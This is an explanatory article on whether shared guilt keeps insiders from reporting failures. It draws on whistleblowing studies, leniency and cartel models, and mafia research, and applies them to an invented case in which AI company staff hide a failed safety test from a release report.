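# Whether shared involvement in wrongdoing deters insiders from reporting failures

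## What it means to share in a failure, and who could report it

Shared involvement in wrongdoing means that several members of an organisation have each helped to cause, approve or hide the same failure. These people usually know most about what happened, but reporting it may expose their own part. Researchers in economics, sociology and law have studied whether this risk keeps them silent, mainly in cartels, bribery and corporate fraud. The risk can also encourage reporting, because a person who expects the truth to come out has a reason to tell it first. The question now arises at companies that develop AI systems. Staff and contractors there test products for dangerous behaviour and sign reports on the results, and much of what could go wrong breaks no law.

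### Whistleblowing

Whistleblowing is commonly defined, following Near and Miceli's *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), as what happens when current or former members of an organisation disclose illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under their employer's control to someone who may be able to act. A practice is "illegitimate", in a sense that goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, if it lies outside what members and society accept that the organisation may do. An employee who only suggests a better way of working is not a whistleblower. Fischer and Gollwitzer (2023) point out in *Whistleblowing Paradigms* that telling only friends or family does not count either. The term covers internal reports, for example to management, and external reports to a regulator, the press or the public, although some scholars reserve it for external reports.

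Near and Miceli added that whistleblowers lack the authority to stop the practice themselves, so a manager who could end it with an order does not quite fit. They also noted that people in some roles, such as internal auditors, must report wrongdoing. Their definition excludes people who have never belonged to the organisation. Jubb's wider definition, which Fischer and Gollwitzer mention, requires only privileged access to an organisation's information, so it includes consultants and contractors. Under that definition, an outside reviewer, meaning an evaluator, auditor or contracted tester who examines an AI system but is not employed by its developer, can also be a whistleblower.

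Under Near and Miceli's definition, a whistleblower may have taken part in the wrongdoing, but other definitions lean against this. *The psychology of whistleblowing* (Dungan, Waytz and Young, 2015) defines whistleblowing as reporting "another person's" unethical behaviour, which leaves little room for someone who reports a joint act. H.W. Wilson, a reference publisher, relays a distinction between whistleblowers and informants, who are often involved in the affair and disclose it to clarify their own role or reduce their liability. Near and Miceli's broader definition suits the present question better because it does not rule out participants or their motives.

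### Participants, beneficiaries and bystanders

Insiders who know of a failure can be participants, beneficiaries or bystanders. A participant helped bring it about, approve it or hide it. A beneficiary gains from it without having taken part, for instance through a bonus that depends on a sale. A bystander knows of it but neither took part nor gains. Participation can be passive. Fischer and Gollwitzer, for example, count a manager who knowingly tolerates fraud as a wrongdoer. A bystander can also become a participant. A colleague who learns that someone has hidden a test result is a bystander, but if she later answers a customer's question as though the result did not exist, she has helped to hide it.

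*Tax Compliance and Whistleblowing* (Breuer, 2013) studies whether rewards encourage people to report tax evasion. It was written when German authorities were buying CDs of client data from employees of Swiss, Liechtenstein and Luxembourg banks. Breuer, an economist, uses "traitorous whistleblowing" for reports by cartel members, bribers and corrupt officials who break up a conspiracy from the inside, and "watchdog whistleblowing" for reports by a third person who observed the wrongdoing but took no part in it. The names are loaded, but the two groups face different risks. Traitorous whistleblowers incriminate themselves and face punishment for their own offences unless the law offers leniency, a reduced penalty for participants who report. Watchdogs may have broken no law, but they risk retaliation such as dismissal, blacklisting, lawsuits or lost pay.

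Most whistleblowing research concerns people who observe wrongdoing without taking part in it. Near and Miceli built their model around an "observer" who decides whether an activity is wrong and then whether to report it. The factors they list for the second decision include the seriousness of the harm, other job prospects and emotional support, but not the observer's own part in the activity. The methods that Fischer and Gollwitzer review have a similar focus. In one scenario study, respondents read about an officer who let soldiers hitchhike at forbidden times and places, and said whether they would report him. In one economic game, a manager can break the law to benefit everyone in the organisation, including the employees who choose whether to report it. Research on participants comes mostly from work on cartels and corruption.

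The philosopher Michael Davis describes whistleblowers as "generally deeply involved in the activity they reveal", in a passage quoted in Oxford University Press's *Whistleblowing*. He thinks it is wrong to model them as onlookers, and he derives their duty to speak from complicity rather than from their power to prevent harm. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew a random sample from lists of notable whistleblowers and judged that between 20% and 33% had been complicit, a range that reflects cases with too little information. At least 90% were insiders. The complicity figure is lower than Davis's "generally" suggests, though much depends on how much involvement counts as complicity. The sample shows that participants sometimes report, but not how often, because everyone in it reported.

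### An invented example: the release report

Suppose a company is about to release an AI model. In one safety test, the model gives working help with a cyberattack when it should have refused. The engineer who ran the test leaves it out of the release report. A safety evaluator signs the report, a manager approves it, and an outside reviewer, whom the company pays for an independent opinion, endorses it.

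| Person | What they know | What they stand to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | The full result, and that the omission was deliberate | Job, company shares, a name for honest work |
| Safety evaluator | An earlier draft contained the test, and nobody explained why it vanished | Job, and standing as a check on the engineers |
| Manager | One test "had problems", and the engineer dealt with it somehow | Position, a bonus tied to the release date |
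| Outside reviewer | The numbering of the tests skips one, and the engineer called the missing test obsolete | Future contracts, access to models, credibility with other clients |

All four are participants, though only the engineer knows the whole story. They also face mutual exposure, meaning that each holds something that could incriminate or discredit another. The engineer has the manager's message about the "problems", the evaluator has the earlier draft, and the reviewer has the engineer's misleading answer. A salesperson who hears about the missing test at lunch, and whose bonus depends on the release, is a beneficiary. An engineer on another project who comes across the test log is a bystander, unless she owns company shares that will rise with the release.

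The usual definition of a whistleblower fits some of these people better than others. The evaluator's role may oblige her to report. The manager can stop the release himself, so he becomes a potential whistleblower only if a superior overrules him. The reviewer qualifies only under the wider definition that covers contractors.

### How involvement could keep people silent

Legal liability is the most obvious reason. At least 17% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample feared legal consequences, while at least 43% feared retaliation. Some of the legal fear was probably about the disclosure itself, since a fifth of the cases came from intelligence work. A participant can be punished for their own offence even when the report succeeds. MoloLamken's *What if a whistleblower is involved in the misconduct reported?*, a law firm's guide, describes a man who disclosed tax evasion at a Swiss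 bank. He was sentenced to thirty months in prison for his own wrongdoing, and in 2012 the US tax authority awarded him $104 million.

That award was a reward, meaning a payment for reporting on top of any reduction in penalty. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, can also pay participants who report, as long as no court convicts them for their role. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Should Culpable Whistleblowers Be Eligible for Rewards?* (2023) defends their eligibility but reports that critics, including the American Bar Association, wanted a stricter rule to avoid encouraging violations.

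People who gain from wrongdoing, whether or not they took part, have something to lose if it is reported. *Whistleblowing* (Schmolke and Utikal, 2016) describes a laboratory experiment in which one player's misconduct left insiders better off, worse off or unaffected. Insiders who were harmed were more likely to report the misconduct than those who profited, but also more likely than those who were unaffected, so the result is at least as much evidence that harm motivates reporting as that profit discourages it. Outside the laboratory, the sums can be large. One of the 26 people interviewed for *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010) said she would have been worth a lot more had she stayed and taken stock options.

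Threats of counter-disclosure arise only among people who hold something against each other. A participant who keeps proof of joint wrongdoing to threaten a partner is using evidence as a hostage. In the release-report example, the manager could threaten to reveal who deleted the test if the engineer complains about the approval. The same kind of threat can also enforce a corrupt bargain. Breuer's review of experiments on corruption describes two in which officials delivered what the briber had paid for because they could be reported.

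Reputation can suffer even where no law applies. All whistleblowers risk ostracism and blacklisting, which Schmolke and Utikal list among the risks of reporting, but a participant must also explain what they signed. Investigators may also suspect the whistleblower of involvement. One of Kesselheim and colleagues' interviewees recalled an undertone in dealings with the US Justice Department of "How much were we involved in this?" However, Beri and Baker mention that complicity might lead someone to report openly to clear their name.

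Loyalty to colleagues affects bystanders too, but participants are especially likely to be reporting people they work with closely. Dungan and colleagues see the decision to report as a trade-off between fairness and loyalty. *Whistleblowing and Group Affiliation* (Bergemann and Aven, 2023) examines how group ties affected reporting among 2,901 US federal employees who knew of illegal or wasteful activity. As employees' ratings of teamwork in their unit rose from lowest to highest, the estimated probability of reporting a wrongdoer inside the unit fell from 61% to 48%, while for a wrongdoer outside the unit it rose from 42% to 59%. Bergemann and Aven attribute this to close colleagues protecting one another and supporting a member who accuses an outsider. The figures do not separate participants from bystanders, so they don't show how much shared guilt adds to the effect of loyalty. They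 do suggest that a friendly relationship with the engineer's team could influence the evaluator in the example even if she had never signed anything.

### What could push participants to report

Insiders who are implicated in a failure have a reason to report it if they fear that someone else will report first. If the failure is going to come out anyway, silence no longer protects anyone, and the person who tells the story first can shape it. Five of Kesselheim and colleagues' 26 interviewees said they had reported the fraud to protect themselves, because they feared its discovery and the legal consequences. They feared discovery in general, not necessarily a colleague's report. Leniency creates a race to report when only the first participant to come forward escapes the penalty, and this is the situation economists have modelled most closely.

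Guilt can affect people even when they face no threat of discovery. One interviewee in the pharmaceutical study thought the company's conduct "only technically illegal" but felt too ashamed to live with it. *Moving Beyond Initiative* cites psychological research in which sales agents also felt guilty after voluntarily acting unethically for their company's benefit. *Go Green, Go Social*, a paper on environmental behaviour, summarises the general view that guilt moves people to repair what they did by confessing, apologising or making amends. But a guilty employee may only apologise to a colleague who cannot act on the problem, or may resign and say nothing.

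*Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches*, a systematic review, covers 19 studies of personal responsibility and willingness to report. In 18 of them, people with a greater sense of personal responsibility were more willing to report. This is weaker evidence about shared involvement than it may seem, because an innocent observer can feel as responsible for doing something about a wrong as a culprit can. The studies also measured intentions, which Fischer and Gollwitzer warn may not have the same causes as actual reporting.

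### Crimes, breaches of policy and failures that break no rule

Leniency matters only where there is a penalty to reduce. In cartel and bribery cases, there usually is one. At an AI company, whether there is a penalty depends on which rules cover the conduct, and deleting the same test can fall under quite different rules.

If the law required the company to give a regulator a complete account of its tests, the omission could be an offence. The engineer would then be in the position of Breuer's traitorous whistleblower, and the state could offer full leniency by cancelling the penalty in exchange for the report.

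The omission might instead breach only the company's own safety policy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes nearly this case, in which releasing a model without following the protocol in a company's safety policy may clearly pose a risk yet violate no existing law. The penalties are then dismissal or lost pay, and the employer decides whether to reduce them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a Microsoft document under which employees can report concerns about the company's safety framework, anonymously if they wish and with protection from retaliation. That protection forbids punishing the engineer for reporting, but it need not stop the company from disciplining the engineer for having deleted the test.

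Finally, the policy might leave the choice of tests to the team, and the engineer might half believe that the failed test was badly designed. Then nobody has broken a rule, although the report misleads everyone who relies on it. A regulator has no penalty to waive, and an American-style reward scheme would have nothing to pay out, because the SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the monetary sanctions it collects. The engineer still risks his shares, friendships and professional reputation. If he fears that the evaluator will speak first, he can still hurry to give his own version, but doing so would not earn him legal immunity.

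## What economic models predict when participants can report one another

Economists compare the expected payoffs of silence and reporting, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. Most of their models leave out loyalty and guilt, but they do explain how the same threat of punishment can keep a participant quiet in one situation and prompt a report in another.

### One participant's choice

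Let g be the participant's gain from the failure, S the penalty for it, and p the probability that the authorities discover it. If discovery also wipes out the gain, silence is worth (1 − p)g − pS. Reporting is worth the reward, if there is one, minus the reduced penalty and the harm from retaliation. The participant reports when reporting is worth more than silence.

Suppose the gain is 20, the full penalty is 100, the harm from retaliation is 10, and the law offers full leniency but no reward. Reporting is then worth −10 whatever the probability of discovery, p. If p is 0.1, silence is worth 18 − 10 = 8, so the participant stays silent. If p is 0.3, silence is worth 14 − 30 = −16, so the participant reports. The two options are equally good at p = 0.25.

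Smaller reductions in the penalty are much less effective. If the law only halved the penalty, reporting would be worth −60, and the participant would report only if p were above two-thirds. With no leniency, reporting would be worth −110, which is worse than silence even if discovery is certain. At p = 0.1, full leniency alone is not enough to induce reporting, but adding a reward above 18 would be.

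A bystander has no gain or penalty at stake but faces the same retaliation. She loses nothing by staying silent and 10 by reporting, so she stays silent at every value of p unless preventing the harm is worth that much to her. The participant reports at p = 0.3 out of self-interest alone. Involvement can therefore make a report more likely if discovery is a real possibility and the law cancels the penalty.

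### Fear that a partner will report first

The authorities may learn of a failure through their own inquiries or from another participant. Suppose their inquiries succeed with probability 0.1, and a participant thinks that a partner will report with probability q. The overall probability of discovery is then p = 0.1 + 0.9q. The participant in the example begins to prefer reporting when p reaches 0.25, which happens when q is only one in six. The partner can make the same calculation, so each has more reason to fear being reported if the other is suspicious.

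This assumes that a participant who reports now is sure to be first. Suppose instead that both people decide at the same time, that only the first report earns leniency, and that chance decides the order if both report. The participant's payoffs are then as follows.

| | Partner stays silent | Partner reports |
|---|---|---|
| Participant stays silent | 8 | −100 |
| Participant reports | −10 | −60 |

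The −60 is the average of −10 for reporting first and −110 for reporting second, which brings both the full penalty and retaliation. Each person does better by matching what the other does, so both keeping quiet and both reporting are stable outcomes. Kapon (2023), in *Persuasion in Evidentiary Mechanisms*, builds a model on preferences of this kind, in which each participant wants the partner to keep quiet but would rather inform if the partner informs. Which outcome occurs depends on what the participants believe about each other, not on mutual exposure alone. With the payoffs in the table, the participant reports once the chance that the partner will report exceeds about 31%. This threshold is higher than one in six because the participant's own report might now come second.

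Participants have a reason to hurry because only the first report counts. If a participant could wait for the partner to report and still escape the penalty, they would lose only the 10 from retaliation when the partner reported, so waiting would always be better than going first.

A regulator can break a stable silence by showing that it already has evidence. If the participants learn that p is 0.3 even when neither reports, silence is worth at most −16, and reporting is better whatever the partner does. Kapon asks how a regulator should release such evidence when the participants can talk to each other. In the version of the model where payoffs change linearly with the strength of the evidence, the best achievable outcome is that both participants inform when the evidence is above a cut-off and neither does when it is below. A simple way to improve on a public announcement is to show strong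 evidence privately to one participant, because the other, who hears nothing, must consider that the partner may have seen it.

Kapon also finds that a regulator can more easily get a group's members to report when they gain unequally. With the numbers used above and p = 0.2, if two participants gain 14 each, silence is worth −8.8 to both of them, slightly better than the −10 from reporting, so silence can last. If the same total is split into 20 and 8, silence is worth −13.6 to the person who gains 8, who therefore reports. The person who gains 20 would have kept quiet but can foresee this, and reports too. In the release-report example, the engineer's shares and the manager's bonus give them more to gain from the release than the safety evaluator has, so on this reasoning the evaluator is likely to report first.

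### Lone offenders and cartels

Economic models of self-reporting began with offenders who act alone. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) consider an authority that examines people at random and fines those who have done harm. An offender who confesses beforehand pays a smaller fine and is not examined. Offenders who care only about average outcomes confess whenever the smaller fine is no more than the full fine multiplied by the probability of detection. With a full fine of 100 and a detection probability of 0.1, they confess if the smaller fine is 10 or less.

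Suppose an offender has a one-in-ten chance of losing 100, which is an average cost of 10. Setting the fine for confessing at 10 keeps that average the same, so it does not encourage more people to offend. The authority saves the expense of examining people who have confessed, and offenders who dislike risk benefit because they can pay a certain 10 instead of risking a loss of 100.

The offender in this model keeps the gain after confessing and has no colleagues to retaliate. The participant in the earlier example would have lost a gain of 20 and suffered retaliation worth 10 by reporting, so at p = 0.1 they stayed silent even when the penalty was zero.

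Members of a cartel, a group of firms that agree to keep prices high, also lose future profits when they report. Motta and Polo (2003), in *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution*, modelled firms that meet repeatedly in the same market. In each period the authority may open a review of the industry. If a firm then confesses, the authority fines the members at the reduced rate and stops the collusion for a time. If nobody confesses, the authority must prosecute without their help and may fail. Firms can compete honestly, collude and confess once a review begins, or collude and never confess.

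In Motta and Polo's model, leniency has two opposing effects. It lowers the expected fine for collusion, because firms can confess if a review begins, so some firms that would have competed under full fines form a cartel. It also brings confessions that shorten investigations and free staff to open new ones. Motta and Polo conclude that an authority able to prevent cartels with full fines should not offer leniency. An authority with fewer resources should usually offer it, and cancel the fine entirely, unless it is so weak that firms do not expect prosecution to succeed.

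A colluding firm needs a larger discount on its fine to confess than a lone offender does. Suppose the full fine is 100 and an unaided prosecution succeeds with probability 0.8. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a lone offender would accept a reduced fine of up to 80. Suppose also that collusion adds 30 to a firm's profit in each period, and that the firm values money one period later at 90% of money today. Under Motta and Polo's condition, the firm confesses only if the reduced fine is below about 19. Roughly 42 points of the drop from 80 come from the model's assumptions about how long prosecution takes, and another 19 come from lost profits.

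Motta and Polo also find that leniency achieves nothing if it is open only to firms that confess before an investigation. Firms that chose to collude had already accounted for the risk of discovery, so they have no reason to reconsider until something changes. An investigation gives them a reason because it sharply raises the chance of a fine. Motta and Polo accept that other changes could have the same effect, such as more cautious managers taking over a firm. Similarly, an engineer who deleted a test months ago may have no new reason to confess until, say, someone unexpectedly asks for the test records.

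*Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust*, Spagnolo's survey of the field, traces the finding about early confessions to a simplifying assumption in Motta and Polo's model, that the authority cannot fine a firm for past collusion once the firm has broken away from the cartel. Without that assumption, leniency can matter even before an investigation begins. A cartel has to be profitable, but each member must also prefer staying in it to cheating, for example by secretly undercutting the agreed price. No court will enforce the agreement, so the members have to enforce it themselves, mainly by threatening a price war, and in doing so they also gather evidence about one another.

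Suppose staying in a cartel is worth 105 to a firm, and undercutting the other members is worth 110 before any fine. If the firm still faces a 10% chance of a fine of 100 for its past collusion, undercutting is worth only 100, so the firm stays. If it can undercut and report at the same time under full leniency, undercutting is worth 110, so the firm leaves. The cartel breaks down even though membership is still profitable. Spagnolo considers this the main attraction of leniency, because it can stop cartels with much lower expected penalties than it would take to make collusion unprofitable.

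Spagnolo (2004), in *Divide et Impera*, describes two further ways in which leniency can destabilise a cartel without any reward. First, it can protect a firm that leaves the cartel against retaliation by the other members. Firms put up with a harsh price war partly because they expect to collude again afterwards, so if the report makes renewed collusion riskier, the threat of such a war becomes less credible. Second, leniency makes joining a cartel riskier, because each member has to trust the others not to report. This risk rises more when only the first report earns leniency. Spagnolo's view had changed since *Optimal Leniency Programs* (2000), which concluded that programmes that only reduce or cancel penalties could not affect organised crime.

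Rewards have a stronger effect. If the authority uses the fines on the other members to pay the first firm that reports, and those fines are high enough, no cartel is stable, and in theory the authority need not spend anything on inspections. The reward must not exceed the total of those fines, or cartel members could take turns reporting and share the profit. In a cartel of three firms with fines of 100 each, the first to report could receive up to 200. The result depends on firms reporting truthfully and courts acting on their reports, and the state cannot take either for granted.

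### When leniency holds a one-off deal together

Leniency can have the opposite effect on people who deal with each other only once. Buccirossi and Spagnolo (2005), in *Leniency Policies and Illegal Transactions*, study an entrepreneur who pays an official for an illegal favour, and note that the same analysis fits other exchanges, such as favours between a manager and an auditor. Whoever delivers first risks getting nothing in return. Cartel members can punish such cheating in later dealings, but the entrepreneur and the official will not meet again, and neither can sue.

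Suppose the bribe is 40 and the favour lets the entrepreneur carry out a project worth 100. The two sides keep a record of the deal, which gives the authorities a 0.1 chance of convicting them. If convicted, each side loses whatever it gained and pays a fine of 100. The entrepreneur pays the bribe first. The official can then do the favour, keep the money without doing the favour, or report the deal.

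Whether the deal works depends on what the entrepreneur would do if the official cheated. She loses the 40 she paid whether or not she reports him. Her expected fine is 0.1 × 100 = 10 if she stays silent and, without leniency, 100 if she reports, so she would not report. The official knows this and can keep the bribe without doing the favour, so she never pays it.

Leniency makes the entrepreneur's threat to report credible if her reduced fine is no more than the fine she expects if she stays silent. That expected fine is the probability of detection times her full fine, which is 10 here.

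| Reduced fine for each side | Entrepreneur's cost of reporting a cheating official | Her expected cost of silence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (no leniency) | 100 | 10 | No deal |
| 20 | 20 | 10 | No deal |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | The deal goes ahead |
| 0 (full leniency) | 0 | 10 | The deal goes ahead |

If the fine for a participant who reports is reduced to 5, the entrepreneur would report an official who kept the money without doing the favour, and the official would lose the 40 and pay a fine of 100. If he reports the deal himself, he forfeits the bribe and pays 5. If he does the favour, he can expect 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 100 = 26, so he does it. The record of the deal gives the entrepreneur a way to punish him for keeping the money, and the promise of leniency makes the threat to use it believable.

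To avoid this effect, the law has to keep the reduced fine above 10 for both sides. If the entrepreneur's reduced fine were 20 but the official's were only 5, they could reverse the order of the exchange. The official would do the favour first and threaten to report the entrepreneur if she failed to pay.

The deal also requires that neither side would rather report than complete it. The official expects 26 from a bribe of 40, so this no-reporting condition fails for him if the reward exceeds 26, because he would then take the bribe and report it. However, the two sides could agree on a larger bribe. The entrepreneur can afford up to 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80, and a bribe of 80 is worth 0.9 × 80 − 10 = 62 to the official. To prevent every feasible deal by rewarding the official, the state must therefore offer him more than 62. It could instead offer the entrepreneur more than 80, the most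 she can expect from the project once she has paid the bribe.

Buccirossi and Spagnolo call leniency "moderate" if it reduces or cancels the penalty but pays no reward, so full leniency counts as moderate. Full leniency makes an isolated participant more willing to report, but it also gives partners in a one-off deal their most credible threat, which is to report a partner who cheats. Leniency can therefore strengthen a partnership whose members mainly use reporting as a punishment for cheating, although it breaks one up when a member can profit by betraying it.

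Buccirossi and Spagnolo show that moderate leniency can have the same harmful effect on some repeated exchanges as on one-off ones. It stabilises them because a partner who cheats can expect to be reported, and so gains less from cheating. In his survey, Spagnolo describes a similar problem in public procurement. If the buyer reruns an auction after learning that the bidders rigged it, a firm that undercuts the others and reports them loses the contract it has just won. Betrayal then brings no profit, and the threat of a report helps to enforce the agreement. He does not expect this in ordinary markets with many small buyers, where a firm can undercut the others slightly, leaving them enough profit that they prefer not to report.

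Lawmakers can also vary the penalty according to what each side has done. *Fighting Corruption with Asymmetric Penalties and Leniency* proposes a form of asymmetric punishment, which punishes one side of a joint offence less than the other. Officials would be punished lightly for taking a bribe and heavily for doing the favour, while the briber would be punished for giving the bribe but not for accepting the favour. An official who has taken the money then has a strong reason to withhold the favour or report the bribe, so the briber has less reason to trust him. The proposal aims to keep bribery risky without weakening the overall deterrent.

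### How organisations spread compromising knowledge

The record in the bribery example gives each side power over the other, but it also makes conviction possible. Larger groups face the same trade-off when they decide who should know what. *How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2006) models a group whose members can each reveal something incriminating about themselves, as the sociologist Diego Gambetta has described criminals doing. Revealing her secret to Bob makes Ann more reliable, because he can then punish her for letting the group down, but it also means that the authorities learn about her if they catch him.

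One of their examples has four members. The group gains 1 for each member who reveals a secret to another and loses 2 for each member the authorities catch. Two members are low-risk, and the authorities have a one-in-four chance of catching each of them without information from another member. If one of these two confides in the other, catching the listener also exposes the speaker. This adds to the group's losses only if the authorities catch the listener and would otherwise have missed the speaker, which has a probability of ¼ × ¾, or 3/16. The expected extra loss is therefore 2 × 3/16, or 3/8. This is well below the gain of 1, so the two low-risk members should exchange secrets.

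The best arrangement for the other two members depends on how likely the authorities are to catch them. If the chance is 30% for each, confiding in each other brings a loss of 0.42 per person, compared with about 0.61 for confiding in the low-risk pair, so the group does best as two separate pairs. If the chance is 50%, the losses are 0.50 and about 0.44, so the other two should confide in the low-risk pair. This becomes the better choice above 7/16, or about 44%, because people who are already likely to be caught lose little by confiding in someone safer.

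In the general model, members who face similar risks do best sharing information in pairs or not at all, while a group whose members face very different risks does best with a well-protected person at the centre who holds information about the most exposed members. If the authorities detect members by looking for criminal activity, the person at the centre may take no part in that activity and still keep the others in line. When equal scrutiny of everyone would lead the group to form pairs, the authorities do better to leave one member alone and watch the others equally. The group then reorganises around the unwatched person, which produces less cooperation than pairs would.

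In the release-report example, compromising information accumulated in drafts and messages as the staff worked, without anyone planning who would hold it. An inquiry that began with the outside reviewer could reach the engineer through his misleading answer, and then the manager through the message the engineer held. The engineer might keep quiet because he fears this chain of exposure, or report early because he expects someone else to start it. Baccara and Bar-Isaac's model does not predict which he would do, because its members choose how to share secrets but not whether to go to the authorities.

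### Leniency for employees and for their employers

*Self-Reporting Schemes and Corporate Crime* (Angelucci and Han, 2015) separates the employee who breaks a rule from the employer who may have tolerated it, whereas most cartel models treat each firm as a single person. The employee can do something that benefits him but makes an accident more likely, such as skipping a slow safety procedure. The employer can set pay to discourage this, or let it happen if prevention costs too much. The employee can confess before an accident occurs, and the authorities audit some of the firms that have accidents.

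Angelucci and Han find that the authorities should give the employee full leniency, at least if employees care only about average outcomes, and should give the employer only a partial reduction. Suppose a hidden violation leads to a conviction one time in five, and a conviction costs the employee 100 and the employer 1,000. If employees can confess without penalty, an employer who wants silence has to promise to cover the employee's fine. Silence then costs the employer 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 in expected penalties and another 0.2 × 100 = 20 for the promise. The authorities should therefore charge the employer 220 when its employee confesses. The employer would rather pay for silence if the charge were 300, and a charge of 100 would make it too cheap to tolerate violations.

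Leniency for employees makes violations more tempting to them, but it can still reduce the number of violations. In the model, an employer who tolerates a violation faces expected costs of 200 if employees who confess still face a substantial penalty, and 220 if they receive full leniency. More employers therefore prevent violations. Some employers who already did so have to pay their staff more, because an employee could otherwise break the rule, confess and go free. The benefit outweighs this cost in the model.

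When the employer discovers the violation and reports the employee, Angelucci and Han would reduce the firm's penalty somewhat and punish the employee in full. This makes silence riskier for the employee, because the employer may report first. Under US cartel policy, by contrast, when a firm is the first to report and earns leniency, employees who cooperate are protected as well. Angelucci and Han credit Hammond with the argument for this policy, which is that protected employees will tell their superiors about illegal acts so that everyone can apply together. An employee who expects to share in the firm's leniency has less to fear from telling a manager, but also less reason to go to the authorities alone.

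### Which assumptions fail in an AI company

All these models assume that the state can remove most of what a participant stands to lose. In the earlier example, the participant gains 20, faces a total loss of 100 on discovery and expects retaliation worth 10. Now only 30 of the 100 is a legal penalty. The rest is a lost job, worthless shares and a damaged reputation, which would also follow a confession. Full leniency removes the 30, so reporting is worth −80. The participant reports only if the chance of discovery is above 83%, compared with 25% when the law could cancel the whole loss. If no law covers the conduct, leniency cannot reduce the loss, so reporting is worth −110 and silence is better even when discovery is certain.

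The employer could make up for some of this. If dismissal accounted for 60 of the loss and the company credibly promised not to dismiss people who come forward, reporting would be worth −50 even without legal leniency, and the threshold would fall to about 58%. A person who confesses may also suffer less damage to their reputation than one whom a colleague exposes, which would lower the threshold further. But an employer's promise is less secure than a published legal rule, particularly if the manager who approved the release has to keep it.

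The models of Motta and Polo and of Buccirossi and Spagnolo also assume that one participant's evidence is enough to convict everyone. But a log can prove that an engineer deleted a test without showing whether he thought the test was faulty. Doubt about his intent makes him less afraid of the evaluator's report and weakens the manager's threat to expose him. Both may still worry about colleagues and future employers, who need less proof than a court would.

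Participants also need some idea of how likely discovery is. In Angelucci and Han's model, everyone can see an accident and knows which firm might have caused it. If a criminal uses an AI model's help in a cyberattack, investigators may never learn that the model was involved, let alone that a test had shown this could happen. The engineer may reasonably put p close to zero, and leniency will not persuade him to report. An outside reviewer entitled to see every test result could raise p considerably, even without changing the penalties.

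Angelucci and Han also assume that violations hurt the firm, and they leave firms that benefit from them to later research. An AI company, by contrast, may gain customers and investment by releasing a model on time, so it may encourage the omission that the employer in their model only tolerates. It then has more reason to pay for silence, and a scheme that relies on employers to encourage confessions is less likely to work.

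Motta and Polo model identical firms, but colleagues at an AI company differ in power. The manager can dismiss the engineer but not vice versa, so retaliation would harm some people more than others. Like cartel members, though, they work together repeatedly, on one release after another, and can punish disloyalty over time. The outside reviewer's position is closer to Buccirossi and Spagnolo's one-off exchange, because the reviewer endorses the report first and hopes for another contract later. If false endorsements were illegal and the law offered the reviewer leniency without a reward, the reviewer could secure that contract by threatening to report the wrongdoing.

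## Sociological accounts of silence among people who hold secrets about each other

In Buccirossi and Spagnolo's model of bribery, a record of the deal lets two people who will never meet again hold each other to it. Sociologists have described similar arrangements among criminals, who sometimes deliberately share compromising secrets. But people also keep quiet when nobody threatens them. Participants may stop seeing the failure as wrong, and colleagues who did nothing wrong may protect a teammate whose help or friendship they value.

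### Compromising information as a hostage

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling imagines a kidnapper who wants to free his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner is willing to promise silence, but once free he would have no reason to keep his word. Schelling suggests that the prisoner confess to something that exposes him to blackmail or, if he has nothing to confess, commit such an act in front of the kidnapper. He compares this to a corporation's "right" to be sued, without which it would find it hard to borrow money because lenders could not rely on its promises.

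Gambetta (2009) devotes a chapter of *Codes of the Underworld* to "information as hostage". Criminals cannot ask a court to enforce their agreements, and they often have good reason to distrust one another. But if each holds evidence of the other's wrongdoing, each can punish a betrayal by denouncing the other. This makes them trustworthy to each other, whatever their characters. A criminal can also reveal one crime to win a partner's trust for a different one.

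In *Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy*, Gambetta and Przepiorka (2019) distinguish one-sided from mutual exposure as part of a theory they then test in a laboratory. Some criminal and political groups require recruits to confess or commit a crime, which gives the group a hold over the recruit but gives the recruit none over the group. By contrast, Chinese businessmen who visit prostitutes together can report one another to the police or to their wives. At an AI company, a manager who had a new evaluator sign an incomplete report but kept his own name off it would gain a one-sided hold over her.

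Information is easier to store, move and hide than a human hostage. The holder also leaves the punishment to someone else, such as the police, who do not know they are enforcing a private bargain. The arrangement depends on enforcers who will act when someone denounces a breach but are unlikely to discover it themselves, because a secret no longer binds anyone once it is out. Gambetta and Przepiorka add that a system with far more rules than it can enforce produces many breaches for people to hold against each other. An AI company with a long safety policy and few checks on compliance could fit this description, with senior managers in place of the police.

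The strategy has weaknesses. Nobody wants to be the first to disclose a secret or can be sure that a partner has destroyed every copy of the evidence. The police may also arrest one partner and offer leniency for incriminating the others. Leniency can sustain a corrupt deal, as in Buccirossi and Spagnolo's model, but not if a partner gains by talking even when the others have kept to the agreement.

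Staff who release a misleading test report probably do not plan to hold secrets about each other. Gambetta and Przepiorka allow for such cases, in which people discover each other's misdeeds by accident and only later realise that the knowledge could bind them.

### Evidence from two criminal groups

Campana and Varese (2013), in *Cooperation in criminal organizations*, tested the theory on telephone calls that Italian police had intercepted from two mafia groups over several months. One was a clan based near Naples that belonged to the Camorra, the Neapolitan mafia. The other was a Russian group that had moved from Moscow to Rome in the 1990s. The data cover 1,370 contacts among 51 members of the Camorra clan and 295 contacts among 22 members of the Russian group.

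Campana and Varese treated both violence and kinship as ways of taking hostages. A member who has committed a violent act risks prison if an associate reports it. A member with relatives in the group is vulnerable because his associates know who his family are and where to find them. In *A matter of mistrust*, an article in the magazine of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, Campana gives the example of Tommaso Buscetta, a Sicilian mafioso who became a state witness. Eight of his relatives were murdered during a mafia war in the early 1980s, and more after he defected.

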